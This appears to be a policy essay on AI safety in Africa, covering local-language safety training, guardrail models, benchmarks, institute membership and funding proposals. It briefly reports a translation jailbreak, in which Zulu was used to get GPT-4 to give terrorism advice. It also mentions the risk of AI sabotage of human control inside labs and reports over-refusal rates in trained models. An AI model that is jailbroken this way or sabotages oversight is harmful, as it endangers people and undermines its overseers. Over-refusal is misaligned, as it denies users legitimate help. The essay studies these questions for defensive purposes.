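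The line between the two kinds of risk is less clear than Orembo suggests. She counts language failures as deployment risks, but a tester who knows the language could find a mistranslated medicine without visiting a hospital. The harm from an unfair welfare decision, by contrast, depends partly on whether the person can appeal. A practical test is whether the harm would disappear if the institution changed and the model stayed the same.

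Iluobe and Selvan think governments pay too little attention to structural risks, such as the concentration of power in a few companies. They suggest that politicians find disinformation or privacy violations easier to deal with than growing dependence on a foreign company, because those harms have identifiable victims and fit existing regulations.

A threat model limited to sudden events would also exclude much of this, although a slow build-up can end abruptly. A health ministry might spend ten years organising its records around one company's model. If the company then withdrew the service, every hospital would be affected on the same day. A threat model that began on that day would miss the decisions that made the country vulnerable.

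### Whether poor countries can afford AI safety

Some people think AI safety is a luxury for countries that lack more basic things. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who argued in 2025 that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while it lacks access to electricity. But his remark is about AI in general, and taken literally, it supports delaying AI adoption rather than adopting AI without checks.

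The stronger version of the argument is that a health ministry that can pay for either a nurse or a safety tester may save more lives with the nurse. Delaying a useful tool also harms patients who have no clinician.

Iluobe and Selvan reply that many of the harms, including disinformation and misuse of surveillance, are already present, so governments cannot wait until they are richer to address them. This is convincing but incomplete, since a present harm may still be less urgent than malaria. They also argue that the conflict between safety and development is partly political, because technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent. This explains why governments might neglect safety, but not how much they should spend on it.

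A poor country would gain little by paying for general alignment research, because other countries can use the results for free. It has more reason to pay for checking a system before it enters the country's own clinics. One percent of the $50 million for the 1,000-clinic plan would pay for more than 150 basic language tests. Monitoring patients would cost much more, but the people introducing the system could reasonably pay for it.

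Some precautions are also more valuable in poor countries. After a disaster, a rich country can borrow money or send patients to another hospital, but a poor country with only one referral hospital may be unable to do either.

### Whether to work where the models are built

There are good reasons to think frontier risk is best reduced where the models are built. A developer that fixes a dangerous behaviour before release protects users in every country. Its staff can also examine training data and unreleased models, which outsiders rarely see.

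Anthropic's policy lends some support to this view. The company expects the near-term risk of AI systems sabotaging human control to lie mostly inside major AI companies, where models could influence how developers train and test their successors. A tester in Accra with access only to the public version of a model could do very little about that. For this risk, a job at a developer or a role as an outside reviewer with greater access would probably be more useful than a new laboratory in Africa.

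The argument is weaker for harms that depend on how people use a model. A developer can train its model to recognise a disease but cannot ensure that a clinic has electricity or that an officer answers an alert. Orembo adds that countries unable to test imported systems must rely on evidence from elsewhere. Users who download an open-weight model can also remove the developer's safeguards, so protection then depends partly on local police, banks and health services.

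Ireri and colleagues want developers to work with African institutions and to offer them computing time and access to models. Developers could then correct their models while local researchers study how they are used. But the developer would still control access, so a regulator that wanted independent results would need a way to test the model without the developer's permission.

Where researchers work matters as well as who they are. If a Kenyan researcher joined a developer in San Francisco to study sabotage by AI models, the field would gain a researcher, but Kenya would have one fewer person who could test a clinic's AI assistant in Swahili.

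## Comparisons that test whether participation makes the difference

The claim that AI safety research loses something through African absence implies that researchers would learn more, or protect people better, if more Africans took part. Nobody can observe that alternative. The best substitutes are cases in which one part of African participation changed, such as the training data or a country's place in an international body, while most other things stayed the same. Few cases come close to this, and in most of those several things changed at once.

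### Safety training in Hausa

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (October 2026) comes closest to an experiment on local data. Researchers in Cameroon, Nigeria, Germany and Britain took 10,000 harmful requests from an English dataset, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated them with Google Translate. Hausa speakers then corrected 3,000 of the translated examples. They fixed the grammar, restored harmful meanings that the software had softened, adjusted the formality and replaced Western organisations with local ones. The other 7,000 remained uncorrected.

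The team used the examples to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, in two stages. In the imitation stage, the model learned to copy the better answers. In the preference stage, it saw both answers and learned to favour the better one. The researchers then gave each version 500 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones, and used Google's Gemini to judge the responses. The table shows the scores out of 100.

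| Version | Harmless requests wrongly refused | Helpfulness | Language quality on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| Imitation, corrected examples only | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| Imitation, all examples | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| Both stages, corrected examples only | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| Both stages, all examples | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

The judge counted no harmful answers from any of the five versions. The untrained model avoided them mostly by writing nonsense, so the study can't show that training made the model safer. Imitation made the model's refusals more fluent, but the most fluent version refused about two and a half times as many harmless requests as the untrained model and was no more helpful. The preference stage removed most of the unnecessary refusals, but also the fluency.

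It is also unclear what the native speakers' corrections contributed. Adding the 7,000 uncorrected examples improved the imitation results but also more than tripled the training data. A fairer test would train one model on the 3,000 corrected examples and another on the uncorrected versions of the same examples, which the researchers must have had.

The study makes a better case for using native speakers as graders. When asked about *dahu*, a Hausa food made from millet, one version described an organisation that looks after animals. Gemini rated the answer helpful and its language high quality. It gave the same ratings to an answer that made up a name for the emir of Kano. Any Hausa speaker who knew the food or the city would have caught these mistakes.

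Local researchers may also make a test narrower. The team dropped four kinds of harm, including privacy violations, as irrelevant to Hausa speakers, although Segun and colleagues treat surveillance as a serious African risk in their agenda. The test still included a request for how to steal candles from Bath and Body Works, an American chain.

### Similar training from Zurich

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), a paper from ETH Zurich, describes similar training with very few native speakers. A language model replaced the harmful phrases in English requests with placeholders such as "illicit substance". It could then translate the harmless template without refusing, and fill in the placeholders in the new language. For some versions, it used local groups, events and institutions from a list it had written itself.

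After training on this material, Apertus-8B, a Swiss open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 1.4% of harmful requests in up to 60 languages, down from 10.3%. The figure for Olmo-3-7B, an American model, fell from 21.5% to 2.9%. Languages left out of the training improved almost as much as those included. But Olmo refused 20% of harmless requests, up from 3%, and Apertus's score in school mathematics fell from 63 to 51.

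These results weaken the argument that only African annotators can make models safer in African languages. But they are averages, which can hide a bad result in one language, and confused answers do not count as harmful. People checked the data in only 11 languages, usually with one or two raters each. Other work is less encouraging about transfer between languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety training carries over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that needs no example answers in the target language, but warns that safety can remain inadequate in languages such as Swahili.

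The Zurich study also offers some evidence on local knowledge. Requests with local names broke the models' safeguards about as often as requests with generic terms, but fewer than half of the failures were the same. Adding local detail therefore exposed failures that translation alone did not. But a model supplied that detail, so harms that nobody writes about online are probably missing, as in AfriGuard.

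### Southeast Asia

Southeast Asia also has many languages with little digital text, but it includes Singapore, a rich state that spends public money on AI safety. Singapore named its AI safety institute in May 2024. Two months later, *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) presented a guardrail model for Singlish. The model's successor now runs on a Singapore government platform. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) then presented a test covering seven countries, and *SEA-Guard* (2026) presented guardrail models for the region.

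The timing makes it unlikely that the institute caused all this. Foo and Khoo worked at GovTech, the agency that builds the government's software, and probably started before the institute had its name. A national programme for language models funded SEA-SafeguardBench. Singapore's general spending on AI is a better explanation than any single institution, and Singapore's income per person is more than 40 times Kenya's.

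*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of what local data adds. The researchers trained the same small classifier on different data and tested it on Singaporean material. Its average F1 score was 80.3 out of 100 when trained on comments from Singaporean forums, 45.3 with public English datasets, and 81.5 with both. The full training set had only about 26,000 texts, and retraining takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor.

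Machine-translated comments in Malay and Tamil made the classifier worse, apparently because the translation lost some of the abuse. Lemofouet and colleagues found the same problem in another Southeast Asian guardrail project. In the Hausa study, uncorrected translations helped. The likely reason for the difference is that Qwen wrote such poor Hausa that almost any Hausa text was useful, while a classifier needs examples that are still abusive after translation.

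Tamil helps to separate the effect of funding from the effect of data. It is an official language of Singapore, so it has the same government and budget behind it as Singlish. Yet LionGuard 2 scored 66.6 in Tamil and 88.1 in Singlish on one test. LionGuard 2 relies on an OpenAI model to turn text into numbers, and neither that model nor the alternatives the team tried handled Tamil well. A well-funded African institute could have the same problem with Wolof or Oromo.

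Singapore's success has also not spread evenly to its neighbours. Tasawong and colleagues paid annotators $18 an hour but found nobody qualified for Lao or Khmer. LionGuard 2 had the lowest average score of all the systems they tested at spotting harmful answers. The comparison is partly unfair, because its developers never designed it for Thai or Burmese, but it shows how little a filter built for one country may help a neighbouring one. An institute in Nairobi or Cape Town would need people in many other places.

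Some of the gap had nothing to do with language. Scores for recognising harmful requests were about 36 points lower for requests for content that breaks local taboos than for general requests, and the drop was as large in English as in the regional languages. Part of the drop may come from the scoring method, which gives lower scores when harmful examples are rarer. Telling SEA-LION, a model trained on text from the region, to consider local norms raised its score in the regional languages by 7 points, but the same instruction did not help GPT-4o. Even without the instruction, SEA-LION scored 5 points higher than GPT-4o in those languages.

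African researchers have produced similar work without the support of a government institute. Singapore held a contest in late 2024 to find safety failures in Asia-Pacific languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report*, and GSMA's challenge did much the same for African languages. AfriGuard includes both a test and a small guardrail model. The main difference is that Singapore's government uses its guardrail model. No African government appears to use AfriGuard's, although it has been available only since October.

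### Kenya's seat and the network's languages

Kenya's membership in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was not the reason the network's tests included Swahili. The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran a pilot in October and November 2024, as the network was forming. The network describes it as a test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that covered general knowledge in 14 languages, among other things. Swahili and Yoruba were among the languages, but Adan and colleagues found no documented African role in the analysis.

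The kind of test changed after Kenya took part. In February 2025, Kenyan annotators read answers to harmful Kiswahili requests, and Vij and colleagues credit the resulting chapter to "Kenya AISI". By July, Kenya had written ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. If all ten were among the 156 tasks used to test each model, they made up about 6% of them.

Yoruba is a useful comparison with Kiswahili because Kenya is a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and Nigeria is not. Yoruba was in the pilot, but it is not among the ten languages that the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) lists for the February exercise. Kenya's membership may therefore have kept Kiswahili in the tests. But the network also tested Telugu, although India is not a member, so membership isn't strictly necessary for a language to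 be included. Two African languages are too few to show whether membership made the difference.

Poverty may not fully explain Kenya's limited role, because Canada, a wealthy country, also has no recorded model runs. Canada translated and annotated Cantonese and Farsi. However, of the four institutes that designed new parts of the July exercise without leading it, only Kenya's has no recorded model runs. Adan and colleagues point out that the documents can't show whether Kenya wanted to run any.

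### What Masakhane has changed

Masakhane, the network of African language researchers, has clearly changed how people measure models. AfroBench combines 22 datasets in one test, and other teams now use Masakhane's questions to compare models. The best evidence of influence on a developer comes from Uhura, a set of translated questions that OpenAI supported. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o includes African-language scores on these questions, which the company might otherwise never have measured.

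It is much harder to show that Masakhane made commercial models better, because developers rarely disclose which datasets they train on and models improved in many languages at once. Scores Anthropic published in February 2026 allow a rough check. They cover nine African languages, of which six were in Masakhane's IrokoBench and three (Malagasy, Somali and Chichewa) were not. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 88.9% in the six and 89.3% in the other three. GPT-5.2 Pro averaged 86.4% and 87.2%.

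This gives no sign that being included in IrokoBench raised a language's score. It doesn't rule out an effect, because other Masakhane projects have covered some of the languages left out of IrokoBench, and the languages also differ in how much text is available in them. Developers could help settle the question by naming the African datasets they use.

### What better models would repair

Researchers outside Africa were the first to find several failures that affect Africans. Researchers at Brown University in the United States used machine translation to get GPT-4 to give advice on terrorism in Zulu. Adan and colleagues also describe a University of Barcelona team that adapted an image model for pregnancy scans to hospitals in five African countries. Ten co-authors from African institutions collected images, but all the analysis took place in Spain, on a single ordinary graphics card, with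 no African analysts on the published record.

Large general models also beat African-adapted ones. In AfriGuard, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 92 across safety, culture and language, compared with about 56 for the best adapted model. These models differ in far more than their training text, so a comparison at equal size is fairer. Azime and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 4B scored 36.0 for safety in African languages, while its African-adapted counterpart scored 50.6. In English, the adapted model scored 8 points lower. Adaptation evidently helps in African languages, but much less than using a top commercial model.

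Better models from elsewhere will therefore probably prevent much of the harm caused by poor comprehension, at least in widely spoken languages. Someone asking in Swahili about a medicine in 2028 may have little reason to care who improved the model. Progress will be slower for languages with very little text, and for people whose phones or budgets limit them to small models.

A better model would not correct the choice of what to test. Researchers at Qhala, a Kenyan company, criticised OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench for neglecting tropical diseases and assuming Western clinical practice. A better model would score higher on the same flawed test. It also would not show a Kenyan regulator whether the developer's results are true, or give patients somewhere to complain.

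Kenyans found the problem with HealthBench, but others might have found it too. A direct experiment would give two teams the same budget, the same models and a month to find failures that matter in northern Nigeria. One team would live there, and the other would work from London with translation software. Independent reviewers would count the serious failures that each team found and the other missed. This would cost little compared with most AI research, and nobody seems to have tried it.

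### Proposals for African institutions

Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute to lead research, testing and policy work. They also propose test sets in at least 25 African languages and a yearly safety forum at African Union level. As of December 2026, no such institute appears to have opened, and no budget for one seems to be public. With 20 staff at an average cost of $50,000, it would need $1 million a year for staff alone, before any spending on computing. Singapore's example suggests that the institute's value would depend on whether governments used its results, and a continental body would have no clinics or ministries of its own.

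Wiaterek and colleagues prefer to work through the Africa AI Council, which they think would be faster. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, initiated the Council, and a summit in Kigali endorsed it in April 2025. Under their proposal, the Council would bring existing experts together in a working group, then set up a permanent task force to check the models in use and advise governments. An existing organisation such as the ILINA Program could host it. Neither the working group nor the task force appears to exist yet.

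A task force could share scarce experts among countries that can't each afford an institute. The main objection is that the Council exists to promote AI, and Wiaterek and colleagues themselves expect it to avoid regulation-heavy positions. Its task force might find it awkward to publish a damaging report about a company that several member states were trying to attract. A written right to publish without the Council's approval would reduce that risk.

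An institute set up through the African Union would have more authority, because it could speak to developers for the whole continent, but it would probably be slow to set up. The Union adopted the treaty for its medicines agency in 2019, and the agency got its first director-general in 2025. Six years is a long time in AI, so a small group that starts now and joins the Union later seems more sensible.

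Training fellowships in Nairobi and Cape Town have already produced research. For example, ILINA members co-wrote Ireri and colleagues' paper on African risk models. But some fellows might have entered the field anyway. The programmes could check by comparing fellows' careers with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place. Some fellows will also take their skills abroad.

Shared test sets are the cheapest of the proposals. Translating 500 requests into 25 languages at ten minutes each would take about 2,100 hours, which comes to $10,000 at the $5 an hour assumed earlier, or $38,000 at the rate Tasawong and colleagues paid. Having native speakers grade one answer to each request would add $3,000 to $11,000 per model tested. Writing the requests from scratch would cost more but avoid most translation problems. Developers should keep some of the requests private, because a model trained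 on those requests will look safer than it is.

### Whether developers would grant access

Shared tests need little cooperation from developers. Anyone can run them on an open-weight model, or on a commercial model through a paid account, though a company may suspend an account that sends thousands of harmful requests. An institute would need the developer's consent to test a model before release or examine its internal computations.

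Developers have so far been fairly generous with credits. IrokoBench drew on five sources of support, including OpenAI, Google and Cohere. But Adan and colleagues found that researchers have to apply again when their credits run out, and that none of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. They also found no documented access to an unreleased model or to the internals of a proprietary one in any of the five African benchmarking projects they examined.

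Joining the international network may not change this. Its first two exercises used open-weight models, which Kenya could have downloaded without being a member. The American and British institutes have tested unreleased models under agreements with developers, but most of those developers have their headquarters or large offices in the two countries, an advantage that an African body would lack.

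African governments have some influence as customers. A health ministry could keep an AI assistant out of public clinics until the developer provided safety results in the languages patients speak and let a local team repeat the tests. A small country that did this alone might just lose the product. If several countries set the same condition, the developer would lose more by refusing, and this may be the strongest argument for acting through the Council or the African Union.

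Without any new institution, the network could also give every member direct access to the models and have each lead at least one part of each exercise, as Adan and colleagues recommend. Kenya could start by running its own ten fraud tasks on an open-weight model and choosing how to score them. The computing would cost very little, and the trial would show whether Kenya lacks the means to run these tests or has never been asked to.
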